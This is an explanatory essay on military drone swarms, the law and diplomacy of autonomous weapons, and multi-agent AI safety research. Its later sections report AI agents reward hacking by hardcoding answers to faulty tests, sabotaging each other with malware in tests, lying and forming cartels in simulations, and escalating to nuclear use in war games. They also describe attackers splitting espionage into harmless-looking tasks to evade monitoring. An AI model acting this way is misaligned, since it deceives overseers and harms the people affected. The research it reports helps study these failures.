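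Weapons have coordinated in limited ways for more than 20 years. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* gives the example of Brimstone, a British missile. When several are fired together, the first attacks the most important target, the second attacks the next, and so on. Russian V2U drones follow a similar order, and their wings have different colours so that each drone can see its place in it. If the first drone misses its target, the second takes over. But a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may move up too early, and the drones behind it then make the same mistake.

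Ukrainian companies have gone further, with much smaller groups. According to The Straits Times, Swarmer had its first reported success in September 2025, with one scout drone and two bombers under a single operator. The operator used the scout to find a target, which the bombers then attacked automatically. Militarnyi reports that drones with Swarmer's software can divide up roles, adjust their routes and respond to losses without a separate human command for each decision. Swarmer says it has tested groups of up to 25 drones. Drones using another Ukrainian system, Pasika, fly to an area by themselves, then circle and stay in radio contact until an operator assigns targets.

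Ukrainians disagree about whether drone swarms are already in use. In The Standard's *Sci-fi or battlefield reality?* (spring 2026), the head of the defence ministry's AI centre says they are still being tested, while Alex Fink, Swarmer's US chief executive, says his company has used early swarm technology in combat since April 2024. Both can be right if they mean different things by "swarm". Fink says people still decide what counts as a valid target. In some missions, the drones fly to an area together and pilots then take over, which is much less than an autonomous swarm.

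The largest figure for combat use comes from Fink and Westlake (2026), who write in *NATO Drones* that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions, or over 100 a day since April 2024. This suggests that the software is in regular use, but it does not show how many missions involved more than one drone or how often the drones changed their plans together. Fink also has a commercial interest in the number.

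The clearest case of routine use is resupply. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes groups of drones that carry supplies to the front. An operator marks an area on a map, and the system calculates collision-free routes for the whole group. The drones take off one after another and fly without satellite navigation, and the operator takes manual control of each one only in the final minutes. One battalion doubled its deliveries within a month. The ministry does not say whether the battalion also received more drones or operators, so the system may not account for the whole increase.

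These supply drones resemble warehouse robots more than a swarm. A central program plans their routes, and they don't appear to negotiate tasks with each other. That may be why the system was ready for routine use. A group can save labour with little cooperation when the route is known and a person handles the difficult last part.

### American and Chinese programmes

The Pentagon is working on how people give orders to such groups. In January 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) announced up to $100 million for software that lets an operator command mixed fleets of autonomous vehicles in plain language. The operator would state the desired effect, limits and timing, and the software would translate these into instructions for each vehicle. Companies compete in increasingly difficult rounds and are eliminated if they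 fail one.

Maritime Magazines' *Team Players* describes similar research on underwater vehicles, in which one person gives general guidance to a supervising agent that assigns roles to the other agents. It adds that existing systems, such as Anduril's Lattice, already do some of this.

Language models may have only a small role in some of the entries. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026) reports that at least two successful bids included an open model from OpenAI. People familiar with the plans said the model would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions, and would not operate the drones or choose targets. In one bid, separate software from Noda AI would control the drones. A winning entry could therefore interpret orders very well even if its vehicles have little ability to cooperate when they lose contact.

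By November 2026, the competition had reached live testing. ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that the judges consider whether each system reduces the operator's workload and how many kinds of vehicle it can command. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the Pentagon will publish the results when the competition ends.

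In a Pentagon video from January 2026, several small drones strike targets in quick succession using Nemyx, software from the American company Auterion. The operator selects the targets. According to Auterion's head, the drones communicate so that if one is lost, another takes over its target. The video is a demonstration, but according to The Straits Times, this ability may already be in use in Ukraine.

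China has mostly shown its progress in demonstrations. The state-owned China Electronics Technology Group flew 119 small fixed-wing drones together in 2017 and later showed a truck that launches drones from tubes. In January 2026, Chinese state television reported that a single soldier could control more than 200 drones. The number of drones alone doesn't show whether a swarm would work in combat, since a light show can involve many more. TechRadar's *Pentagon launches high-stakes AI drone swarm challenge* explains that light shows depend on pre-programmed routes and central control, and would not survive hostile conditions. To judge the Chinese swarms, outsiders would need to see what the drones do after several are lost or the link to the soldier is cut. There is no public record of their use in combat.

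### Numbers, speed and soldiers' lives

Supporters of drone swarms point to a shortage of personnel. The Straits Times reports that even a small drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it, so a hundred drones might need 600. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon alone plans to buy about 60,000 small drones after one recent competition. Without software that lets one person direct several drones, armies may have far too few operators for the drones they own.

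Speed is another reason to let drones coordinate themselves. Fink and Westlake argue that decisions take too long when people have to manage every drone separately. A group that divides its own tasks can replace a lost member immediately. The Straits Times suggests that swarms could also change who benefits from drones. So far, cheap drones in Ukraine have mostly helped defenders, who can watch and attack from a distance. If an attacker could concentrate many drones in one place quickly, it might break through defences that now hold.

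Ukraine's deputy commander-in-chief, Andrii Lebedenko, gave a simpler reason in a report by the news agency AFP, carried by The Standard. He said the main purpose is to save the lives of Ukrainian soldiers, who face a larger army. The supply drones support this argument, since each delivery by air can spare people a dangerous journey. It is harder to apply to a whole war, because the enemy can also acquire swarms and use them against soldiers it could not otherwise reach.

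Even some people who want more autonomy think swarms receive too much attention. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who heads the Ukrainian autonomous drone company The Fourth Law, called swarms "totally overhyped" at a conference on drone autonomy in Lviv, The Standard reports. He thinks each drone must first be able to navigate, recognise targets and complete its mission. This order is reasonable, because drones that cannot find their way alone have little to contribute to a group.

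### What could make a group fail

Jamming is the most obvious danger, and it becomes more serious as groups grow. If every drone sent its information directly to every other, ten drones would need 90 one-way links and a hundred would need 9,900. Methods like the bundle algorithm avoid this by having drones communicate only with their neighbours, but information then takes longer to reach the whole group. The Straits Times reports that some Ukrainian analysts expect mature swarms of tens of drones to take another two or three years, largely because the radio networks are hard to scale up.

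A group can also act efficiently on wrong information. Fink and Westlake, who want NATO to adopt these systems quickly, warn that autonomy does not make up for unreliable intelligence and can speed up its consequences. People may have little chance to correct a mistake once they lose contact with the drones. An enemy can deceive the group with decoys. If one drone reports a decoy as a real target and the others accept the report, several drones may be wasted attacking it, whereas the same error by a drone operating alone would waste only that drone.

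Models may also fail in unfamiliar conditions. Developers train them on images and situations they can collect or simulate, but smoke, snow or a newly painted vehicle may look different from anything in that material. A demonstration on a known range, such as Scout AI's, provides little evidence of how a system would perform in such conditions. Tests would have to include places and objects the developers had not seen, and the results would have to include the failures.

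Adding drones does little to prevent misidentification if they all have the same fault. Suppose each of three drones has a one in ten chance of misidentifying an object. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong only once in a thousand cases. If the same software fault causes every error, all three will be wrong once in ten, and their agreement will make the mistake look confirmed. Different sensors or software would reduce this risk, but buying thousands of identical drones is cheaper. Misidentifying a person rather than an empty truck also raises legal questions and may provoke retaliation.

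Official forecasts also warrant caution. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* argues that programme managers who compete for money tend to exaggerate what a new technology will soon do, and that its long-term effects are often underestimated. Ukraine's swarm programme fits the first claim. In February 2025, Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister for digital transformation, expected the first swarm to enter service by the end of the year. More than a year later, officials still described swarms as being in testing, while the smaller, simpler groups were already in use.

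## Law, responsibility and escalation when military agents act as a group

Most of the legal debate on autonomous weapon systems (weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human action) concerns single machines. An officer who orders a missile strike on a bridge has chosen the weapon, the place and the target, but one who sends out a group of drones may approve only the task. The drones then select which of them attacks, where and against what, and can revise those choices several times on the way. The resulting attack can differ from the one the officer had in mind even if every machine works as designed.

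### An approved attack that changes on the way

The law of armed conflict has no separate rules for groups of machines. Three general rules matter most:

- Distinction: attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians or their property.
- Proportionality: they must not attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage.
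- Precaution: they must do everything feasible to check the target and limit civilian harm, and must call off an attack that turns out to break either of the other rules.

Suppose an officer sends eight drones against three rocket launchers that are shelling a town from an orchard. Two are scouts with good cameras, and the other six carry explosives and have cheap cameras. The software allows an attack only after a scout has confirmed the target. The officer knows that the nearby villagers left the day before. At 14:00 she approves the mission and limits it to the orchard and to one hour. Based on what she knows, the attack meets all three rules, because the launchers are military objects, she expects no civilian deaths, and she has arranged for a check before each strike.

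At 14:10, jamming cuts her link to the drones and both scouts crash. The remaining drones can still communicate over short distances, and they make one of the armed drones the new scout. The software's condition is still met, because a drone with the role of scout will confirm each target. But the new scout's camera cannot reliably tell a launcher from a lorry loaded with irrigation pipes, so distinction now depends on a sensor the officer would not have trusted. Precaution calls for another check, such as a look from a different angle, and for holding fire if doubt remains. The doubt also affects proportionality, since a strike that may hit a lorry offers less military advantage than one that is certain to hit a launcher.

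At 14:25, two launchers are burning and a bus full of returning villagers stops beside the third. That launcher is still a lawful target, but attacking it could now kill a dozen civilians. The military advantage may also be smaller, if the launcher has fired all its rockets. The officer doesn't know that her comparison of civilian harm and military advantage is out of date. One drone may have seen the bus and sent a message that hasn't reached the drone about to strike.

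Two more problems arise only because the drones are a group. If each of the six armed drones risks one civilian death, together they may risk six, although the officer would have accepted one at most. Drones that lose contact with each other may also choose the same target. This only wastes time when they are taking photographs, but here a second drone could hit a launcher that is already destroyed, just as people arrive to help the wounded.

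The officer could prevent much of this by requiring in advance that only a drone with a good camera acts as scout, that the limit on civilian harm applies to the whole group, and that the drones return if they see people near a target or lose the link for five minutes. Under these conditions, no drone has to judge whether a military advantage justifies a death, because the group stops when the facts behind the officer's judgement no longer hold. However, an enemy who learns the conditions can stop the attack by jamming the link or parking a bus near the target.

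### What American policy requires

The current version of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them. Some defences against incoming attacks are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive the reviews in urgent cases. Tests must show that a weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must also keep to the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or ask an operator.

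In the orchard example, those limits would not have saved the villagers, because the bus arrived inside the approved area and within the hour. The requirement for realistic tests is more useful if testers treat the eight drones as one weapon. Testing each drone separately would not show what happens when an armed drone takes over as scout. Definitions are also disputed well beyond this example. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the terms because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

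The directive may soon change. In June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it, but no new version had appeared by late September, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian-language summary of Washington Post reporting.

NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the US military has already revised a separate document on how it chooses targets. The revision, approved in April, describes a future in which AI starts actions and people monitor them, whereas today people start them. It says the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. A Pentagon official responded that a person is always "in the loop for critical operational decisions" and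 that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both accounts can be true, since the official was describing present practice and the revision describes a future one.

### The negotiations in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its members decide by consensus, so one government can block a proposal.

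The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the laws of war, wants a binding treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, its 2021 recommendations propose limits on the types of target and the area, duration and scale of use, as well as human supervision with the ability to intervene. The ban on unpredictable weapons could matter most for groups. A commander can predict the effects of eight drones that only divide up three target launchers she has already identified. It is much harder to predict the effects of a group that also looks for new targets and changes its own methods.

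In early September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, as Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. It was weaker than earlier drafts. According to RTVI, American and Russian diplomats spent about 15 hours on the last day removing requirements that such systems be predictable and reliable, that users take ethics into account, and that a person check targets chosen by AI before a strike. Each country had brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

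Of these, the human check was the most important for the orchard attack, because it would have required the drones to wait for the officer or return home after they lost contact. The Washington Post noted that some of the deleted points resemble the Pentagon's own directive. A government can have reason to keep such points out of a treaty even when its own policy includes them, because it can rewrite or waive the policy but would have to keep to the treaty.

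The convention's review conference ran from 16 November until the early hours of 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Diplomats told InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek report, that Russian objections about procedure had forced some formal sessions to be cancelled.

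The compromise requires a group of government experts to develop an "instrument" within two years and recommend whether it should be binding, but any member can still refuse to make it law. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate one.

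The opponents have little support in the UN General Assembly, but its resolutions cannot bind them. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution in October 2026 with 163 states in favour. The full Assembly had adopted the previous year's resolution on 1 December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). Some of the opposition is new, as only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against the 2024 resolution, according to Human Rights Watch's *killer robots un vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). China, India, Israel and Ukraine were among the 15 states that abstained that year, and the United States neither voted against nor abstained.

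The hesitant states want different things. The United States has long argued that the existing laws of war are sufficient. China has said it would support a ban, but a 2022 Chinese working paper defined the weapons to be banned very narrowly, as ones that, among other features, nobody can stop after launch and that kill indiscriminately. Such a ban would not cover a swarm with a working recall signal.

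Some observers and former officers think governments should prepare to negotiate outside the convention, where no opponent could block them. Campaigners took this route to the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, which the United States, Russia and China never joined. Richard Lennane, a disarmament adviser at the ICRC, argues in Главком's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, a Ukrainian report, that treaties on mines and on chemical and biological weapons have changed how armies fight. But limits on autonomy would be harder to inspect than a ban on mines, which are visible objects, because two identical drones can run different software. An inspector who finds that a drone waits for human approval cannot know what it will do after the next update.

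### Who answers for a wrongful attack

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He holds that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for deaths like these, and then considers who that could be.

Sparrow considers who could be held responsible when an autonomous aircraft chooses its own targets. The designers may have warned the army that the aircraft could make such choices, and they control it less the more it learns and decides for itself. The commander sent the aircraft, but if it really chooses its own targets, her orders did not determine what it did. The aircraft made the choice, but it cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it in any meaningful sense. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are not fully under their commanders' control but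 are not fully responsible for their actions either. He concludes that using these weapons would be wrong because nobody can be held responsible for what they do.

The argument depends on the claim that it is unfair to blame people for what they could not control or predict in detail. One reply is that we often blame people in such cases. Somebody who lets a dangerous dog loose in a park is to blame for the bite, even though they did not choose the victim. Marcus Schulzke argued similarly in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013) that civilian and military leaders share responsibility because they decide the conditions under which the weapons act. On this view, a commander who cannot predict a weapon well enough has a duty not to launch it.

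Under the doctrine of command responsibility, courts can convict commanders who knew, or should have known, that their subordinates were committing crimes and who failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine is hard to apply to machines because a drone has no criminal intent, so there may be no crime by a subordinate for which to convict the commander. Prosecutors could still charge her over her own decision to launch the drone, but war crimes usually require more than carelessness. The state can owe victims compensation even if no individual is guilty, but this does not fully answer Sparrow's concern that a person should be held responsible.

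The other reply places duties on people who act long before the battle. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its member states to review whether a new weapon would be unlawful. The United States has not joined it but conducts its own reviews. For the orchard group, testers could start by listing which drones might survive. With up to two scouts and up to six armed drones, there are 3 × 7 − 1 = 20 combinations with at least one survivor, few enough to test them all. But each combination would also need tests with jamming, bad weather and civilians nearby, so the number of tests rises quickly. The loss of both scouts was an obvious risk, so if nobody tested it, somebody failed in a duty and can be held responsible.

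The case is harder if the testers covered every combination they could reasonably think of, the designers disclosed the known limits, and the officer set sensible conditions, yet the group still killed the villagers through an exchange of messages that nobody had foreseen. This may simply be an accident, like a shell that goes astray because of a hidden flaw. Sparrow would reply that a shell does not choose, so his argument is strongest against groups that form new plans and weak against groups that divide up a fixed list of targets by a known formula.

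Groups seem to widen the responsibility gap in practice. More people contribute to the result, each contributes less, and investigators have to reconstruct an exchange among drones that may have been destroyed along with their records. War on the Rocks makes a similar point about agents in general: people can remain formally responsible while operators, companies and public authorities each understand and control only part of what happens. Armed forces could partly address this by naming one officer who answers for the whole group and by storing a record of every change of role on several drones. That officer would need the power to refuse a launch, so that she is not blamed for one she could not stop.

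### How a group could escalate a crisis

A mistaken attack can also start or widen a war, and groups can make a false alarm more likely. Suppose each drone in a border patrol has a 0.1% chance per hour of wrongly concluding that it is under attack, and one such report makes the whole group return fire. A single drone would make the mistake about once in 1,000 hours. In a group of 100, the chance that at least one does so is

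1 − 0.999<sup>100</sup> ≈ 9.5% per hour.

If the group waits for two drones to report an attack, the chance of a false alarm falls to about 0.5%, provided the drones' errors are independent. Waiting for the second report takes time, and if the drones are identical, the same flash of sunlight may fool several of them.

Another danger is that language models give aggressive advice or make aggressive choices in a crisis. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), eight agents each led an invented country for 14 simulated days. Each day, they chose from 27 actions that ranged from talks to nuclear attack. The study used five models that are now obsolete, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and tested each in a neutral setting, after an invasion and after a cyberattack. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly,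 and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, which an army would be unlikely to choose.

Payne (2026), of King's College London, used much newer models in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each led a nuclear power against another model or a copy of itself. The 21 games had more than 300 turns in total. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and an action. The two did not have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

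In 20 of the 21 games (95%), at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war was rare. No model ever surrendered or gave in to its opponent's demands, though the models sometimes reduced the violence. Threats provoked the other side more often than they restrained it. GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline but could escalate sharply when one approached. A developer who tested it only in games without a deadline would have missed this.

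The 95% figure comes from simulated crises and doesn't estimate how often AI would use nuclear weapons in a real one. Payne designed the crises to be severe, gave the models a scale of escalating actions that included using nuclear weapons, and judged who had won. Models that know many war games from their training text may have treated this as another one, in which nobody dies. No government lets a language model order a nuclear attack, and leaders have advisers, allies, and officers who can object or delay. A simulation can still reveal a tendency that deserves further tests.

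*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared teams drawn from 214 national security experts with language models simulating such teams in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario strongly affected the models' behavior. The comparison helps only a little, because the experts were also playing a game and the models were older than Payne's.

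Rivera and Payne both had a single agent decide for each country, so their experiments don't show whether several agents on the same staff would restrain each other or talk each other into an attack. In Flag Game, pressure from other agents led one model to abandon correct beliefs, so an agent that is right to urge caution might also give way. This matters in practice because language models already help armed forces find targets. According to RTVI, the US military used Anthropic's chatbot to identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran.

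### Restraint and the fear of falling behind

A November 2026 essay in War on the Rocks urges defence establishments to act before swarms of agents enter chains of command. Its main evidence is the July incident at OpenAI, in which the company took about two months to understand its agents' unauthorised messages. Such a delay would be far too long in a war. The essay also calls AI companies' promises to slow down "performative restraint", because the companies still decide what counts as dangerous and hold the data that outsiders would need for independent checks.

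The July agents' behaviour is more relevant to planning staffs and orchestrators built on language models than to drones that share out targets by a fixed formula, for which it is poor evidence. A military orchestrator ordered to destroy three launchers, one of which has already left, faces an impossible task, as many of the July agents did.

The opposing argument is that rivals will not wait. If one side needs a person's approval for every shot and the other does not, the slower side may lose drones, positions and soldiers. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that on 30 September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer and said that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it".

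This argument is most convincing where seconds count, as in defending a ship against incoming missiles. It is weaker for planning an offensive, when officers usually have time to check what the agents propose. Any speed advantage also disappears if both sides adopt the same technology, and both then have less time to notice a mistake. Each government may still prefer that outcome to being the only one that holds back, which is why supporters of a treaty want its limits to apply to everyone.

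A government that does not want to wait for a treaty can keep experimenting while it withholds authority over weapons. Agents could gather information and draft plans, and drones could practise against empty trucks. Before the government gives a group of agents any authority to attack, evaluators could set the group an impossible task, cut its link to the commander, and put civilians where the plan shows none. The evaluators would need to see the group stop repeatedly, in places its developers had not prepared it for.

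## Whether safe agents make a safe group

AI companies mostly test their models one agent at a time. A team whose agents all pass may still be unsafe, because some properties of the members don't carry over to the group. Suppose two agents both obey any order to shut down. One runs an online shop, and the other has the job of restarting programs that stop. If an engineer shuts down the first, the second will restart it a moment later, although neither agent has disobeyed anyone.

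A group can also do things that its members would refuse to do alone. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* gives the example of a hacking group that used Anthropic's Claude for espionage in 2025. The hackers had the work split into harmless-looking tasks, which they gave to separate agents. Each agent saw too little of the work to recognise the espionage, and Anthropic's monitoring failed for the same reason.

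Those hackers meant to do harm, but a group can also cause harm when none of its members intends to, which is a harder case. In Bariach and Law's example, fishing captains copy the few who ignored a warning.

### Three ways for a group to fail

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies group failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

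In miscoordination, agents share a goal but choose incompatible actions. Hammond and colleagues trained one model to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as American drivers do, and another to pull over to the left, as Indian rules require. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Models without this training failed in only 2.

Agents are in conflict when they have different goals. Brandsit's *AI agents are capable of cooperating. And of sabotaging one another* describes an experiment in which Anthropic told three Claude agents to each convert the same program into a different programming language. The agents did not know about each other at first and took each other's changes for deliberate obstruction. They blocked each other's accounts, shut down each other's processes and released self-replicating malware. This happened on isolated test machines, so it is weak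 evidence of what agents would do in a real company.

Agents collude when they cooperate where people want them to compete. German petrol stations began widely adopting pricing programs in 2017. Profit margins then rose by 28% in places with two competing stations, which strongly suggests that the programs had learned to avoid undercutting each other. More capable agents might also hide such cooperation from whoever monitors them.

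Hammond and colleagues add seven risk factors that can lead to any of these failures.

| Risk factor | Example |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries: some agents know what others do not | A buyer's agent can't check a seller's claims about a used car, so a good car goes unsold |
| Network effects: small changes spread through many connections | A model rewrote news articles eight times, and correct answers to questions about them fell from 96% to under 60% |
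| Selection pressures: training or competition favours bad traits | Agents inherited successful strategies from earlier ones, and those running GPT-4 became less cooperative over the generations |
| Destabilising dynamics: agents keep reacting to each other | Two pricing programs on Amazon ended up asking $24 million for a biology textbook |
| Commitment and trust: agents cannot make believable promises, or cannot go back on them | An automatic system for nuclear retaliation makes a threat believable, but people may be unable to stop it after a false alarm |
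| Emergent agency: the group has goals or abilities that no member has | Programs that each filter out unpopular posts could together shift users' political views |
| Multi-agent security: groups create new openings for attackers | A model with strong safeguards and one with weak safeguards together produced insecure code in 43% of attempts, compared with under 3% for either alone |

These examples show that such failures are possible, but not how common they are. The example of emergent agency is hypothetical, because in early 2025 Hammond and colleagues knew of no case that involved advanced AI and posed an obvious risk. They expect miscoordination to become rarer as agents get better at communicating. Conflict and collusion could get worse, since more capable agents can pursue clashing or unwanted goals more effectively.

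Making each agent tougher can make the group less safe. According to Anderson, Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, and Claude then lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated business competition. Anthropic attributed this partly to that training and partly to training for business tasks. The behaviour disappeared when the company left out both kinds of training.

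### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Trading volume rose to almost eight times its level at the same time the day before, as high-frequency trading programs bought and sold far faster than people could follow. Later studies cited by Hammond and colleagues concluded that these programs contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market, but did not cause it.

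Cautious trading programs can deepen a fall in price. Suppose that in a simplified market, ten programs protect their owners by selling when the price has dropped by a set amount: 1% for the first program, 2% for the second, and so on up to 10%. Each sale lowers the price by another 1% of its starting value. An initial drop of 1% triggers the first program, whose sale triggers the second, and so on until the price is 11% lower. If each sale lowered the price by only 0.5%, the fall would stop at 1.5%. Each program would seem sensible when tested alone, and nobody could predict the crash without knowing how the others would react.

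Unlike a team, the trading programs belonged to competing firms, had no common task and affected each other through prices. Agents built on language models can discuss a problem before acting, which might prevent some chain reactions, but they can also pass on a bad idea or a false excuse, which the trading programs could not do through prices. Trading could also be halted for everyone during the crash, while a company whose agents work in many places may have no single way to stop them all.

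The comparison is closer when many agents respond to the same signal in the same way. Hammond and colleagues warn that this could become common if a few models control a vast number of seemingly different agents.

### A shortcut that spread

In teams of agents, bad conduct can spread by example. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments at Harvard Business School with agents that wrote code. One of the tests for each programming problem was faulty, so every correct program failed it. Agents were instructed not to tamper with the tests or write code that recognised particular test inputs, and to stop and explain why if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if, for example, it added a line that returned the wrong answer needed to pass the faulty test.

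In one experiment, teams of 4 or 16 agents worked in rounds, and each agent could read the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check had labelled this code as accepted if it passed all the visible tests and as rejected otherwise. Of the agents that saw cheating code labelled as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These agents ran GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model that cheated 7% of the time when working alone.

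The gap between 94% and 4% may exaggerate the influence of teammates, because agents were not randomly assigned to see a cheat. Some problems are probably easier to cheat on, so agents working on them would be more likely both to see a cheat and to write one. Vaid addressed this by planting cheats in the file. 44% of Luna agents cheated when the file contained no accepted cheat, and 96% did when it contained one. Two other OpenAI models also cheated more when the file contained an accepted cheat. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%.

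A badly worded rule can start the cheating before any agent has set a bad example. Among agents with no example to copy, 30 of 68 cheated when their instructions included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without it.

Vaid also tested the same cheat with a different label. When agents were told that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, the share that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Seeing an accepted cheat seems to teach agents both that cheating is allowed and how to do it, and they still learn how to do it when the cheat is rejected.

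To test how far cheating could spread, Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each seeing the work of six neighbours. The share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after a cheat was planted to 30% three rounds later. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate test, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated more on a new problem in the same conversation (70%, against 32% for agents that had not seen one). When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. The habit of cheating therefore seems to depend mostly on what is in an agent's context window.

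Excuses can spread too. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) reports another randomised experiment. Among agents that cheated, 13.7% of those that had received a message from a cheating teammate called their cheating normal practice, compared with 3.4% of those whose teammate was silent. One agent wrote that "the team norm is to hardcode for broken suites", meaning that the team wrote expected answers into its code when tests were faulty.

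Not every model copies the cheating it sees. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it could see an accepted cheat. But another study that Vaid cites found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Vaid's results come from programming tasks that no agent could complete honestly, and four fifths of the agents ran the same model. Language models judged which submissions were cheats, without information about what each agent had seen. The experiments therefore show how easily cheating can spread once it begins, but not how often it begins in ordinary work. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July also had many impossible tasks, which makes the experiments more relevant to that case.

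### Teams that put the business first

A team can neglect a principle even if no member sets a bad example. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks that set business goals against ethics. In ten of them, a consultancy made up of agents wrote a business plan for a client. Each task came from a case in which a US agency had accused a company of breaking the law. For example, the task in which a regional bank wanted higher profits came from the case of Countrywide, a lender that had pursued profits through discriminatory loans.

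The other two tasks involved writing software. One program recommended news articles, and false stories attracted more views. The other selected which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

On average, the teams did better than single agents at business and worse at ethics. The teams and the single agents ran Claude Opus 4.1. For the business plans, the researchers also gave the single agent a list of the team's roles and asked it to imagine the team's discussion, so that role-playing alone would not explain a difference. A model graded each plan for business value and for how well it followed the principles Anthropic trains Claude to follow. For the software, the researchers measured either views and false stories or costs and missed sepsis cases.

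Part of this gap arose because single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. When the researchers excluded refusals, the gap in the business plans shrank from 2.92 to 2.27 points on a seven-point scale. To check the AI grader, they also asked people to rate 74 plans. On a scale from 0 to 1, the raters gave the teams' plans 0.38 for ethics and the single agents' plans 0.72.

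The transcripts suggest how the teams went wrong. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did their part without considering whether the plan was ethical. Some agents with broader roles objected, but other agents ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one news task, an agent that had written a fairly balanced program approved a teammate's plan to maximise misinformation. Anthropic wrote in its summary of the software tasks that no agent kept track of the ethical goal for the whole system.

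A better model sometimes helped. The table shows how far teams fell behind single agents on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Gap with Claude Opus 4.1 | Gap with Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Business plans | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |

With Opus 4.5, the gap between single agents and teams almost disappeared in two cases. In the third, both improved by the same amount, so the gap stayed the same. These results are evidence that groups are not always less ethical than their members, but they also mean that a company cannot infer a team's behaviour from testing one agent.

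Shen, Zhu and colleagues found no consistent gap between teams and single agents in OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics both alone and in teams, and GPT-5 mini often failed to follow the instructions for working in a team. The researchers also designed the tasks so that unethical choices paid off, which is not true of many ordinary tasks. Their results show that a team can be less ethical than one agent, but not how often this happens in practice.

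### Reviewers with the same blind spots

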